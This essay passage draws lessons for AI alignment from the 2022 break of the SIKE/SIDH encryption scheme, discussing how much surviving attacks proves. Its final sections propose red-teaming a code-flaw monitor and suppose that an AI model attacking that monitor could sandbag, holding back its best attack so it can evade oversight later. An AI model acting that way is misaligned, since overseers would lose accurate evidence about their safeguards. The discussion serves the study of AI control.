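According to a talk by Castryck and Decru, the best earlier general attack using an ordinary computer took around p^(1/4) steps, where p is the prime number that sets the size of the problem. For SIKEp434, p is about 2⁴³³, so that attack would take roughly 2¹⁰⁸ steps, or about ten million billion years at a billion steps a second. The published 2023 version of Castryck and Decru's own attack took about ten minutes.

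Other people could check the result by running the code. By 1 August, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had prepared slides titled *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022). He planned to demonstrate the attack on a puzzle for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, and said that the attack took less than five minutes. Within days, NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* described a version of the attack in free software. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure.

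### What survival shows

Cryptographers trust methods that have survived attempts to break them because they cannot prove that those methods are secure. An unconditional proof that even one method of public-key encryption is secure would also prove that P ≠ NP, settling one of the Clay Institute's seven problems. Designers instead prove that breaking their method would require solving another problem, which they assume is hard. SIKE's designers had such a proof too. The attack showed that the problem it relied on was much easier than they had thought, but exposed no mistake in the proof.

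Surviving public attack shows that the obvious attacks fail and that finding a better one was too hard for the people who have tried. Survival is stronger evidence when skilled people have tried many different approaches and would gain from succeeding. SIDH had done fairly well by this standard. It had survived for eleven years, and in 2019 Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny had presented a paper called "How to not break SIDH". By July 2022 Martindale and Luciano Maino were working on ideas similar to Castryck and Decru's. Kani had published his theorem fourteen years before SIDH existed.

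Other researchers had already used the two extra points to attack some variants of SIDH, though not the versions in SIKE. Someone who only counted the years without a successful attack on SIKE would have missed these signs that attacks were getting closer.

A rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a crude estimate of the chance that something will fail, based only on how long it has survived. After n years, the chance that it fails in the next year is 1/(n + 2), which for SIDH in 2022 was 1 in 13. The rule treats every year alike, which is wrong here because the competition attracted more attackers. Still, SIKE was not an isolated case. Earlier in 2022, Ward Beullens had broken the weakest version of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop.

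By contrast, a successful attack can show at once that a scheme is insecure. Castryck and Decru relied partly on unproved assumptions to explain why their method was fast, but nobody needed those assumptions to see that it recovered keys. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* later proved that a related attack runs in polynomial time when the attacker knows enough about the starting curve. The proof assumes the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader version of the conjecture in Hilbert's eighth problem.

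### What an alignment list could copy

Alignment researchers would find it easy to copy the practice of publishing dated editions. A reader of the 2005 security list knows which threats its authors had in mind, and can look up in an appendix what they thought had changed since 1999. A similar appendix to the 2016 alignment list could record that distributional shift had split into two problems, and that scalable oversight had come to include work people cannot judge. It could also show which items researchers had retired, and whether they had solved them, narrowed them or passed them on to another field.

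However, somebody has to do this work. The council refused to commit to a schedule because of the administration involved, and twenty years passed before the next list. Alignment researchers could hardly wait that long, so they would need a shorter document, easier to revise.

They could also state the conditions of attack as exactly as NIST did. Suppose a company says that its monitor catches AI agents that insert security flaws into code. The company could let a red team read the monitor's code, write the agent's instructions and make 1,000 attempts. It could agree in advance that the monitor fails if more than ten flaws get through. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a method except the secret key, and the company could similarly assume that the agent knows how the monitor works.

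This would give the company an exact definition of a broken monitor, but not of a misaligned model. NIST's game covers most of what people want from encryption, which is to keep a message secret, though it leaves out some attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use. By contrast, the monitor might pass its test while the agent deceives users in ways unrelated to code. ARC's contest had a broader aim, but its judges had to decide which counterexamples were plausible.

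The attackers may also have different motives. A cryptographer who breaks a famous cipher has good reason to publish the attack, although a spy agency might keep it secret. If a company uses an AI model to attack its monitor, a model that wanted to get past the monitor later could hold back its best attack. Stopping the model's attacks would then be much weaker evidence that the monitor is secure than stopping attacks by people who were trying hard to beat it.

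Surviving attacks also means little until people have had a long time to attempt them. Researchers studied the same SIDH scheme for eleven years, but companies replace AI models within months. A new model might get past a monitor that no earlier model could evade, so researchers would have to repeat the attacks with each generation.

NIST could drop SIKE before it became a standard. Google and Cloudflare had tested it, but always together with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both. Withdrawing SIKE would not have protected messages already recorded by an attacker if they had relied on it alone. AI companies have no comparable waiting period for alignment methods. They already use these methods on models with hundreds of millions of users, and often learn about failures only after release.
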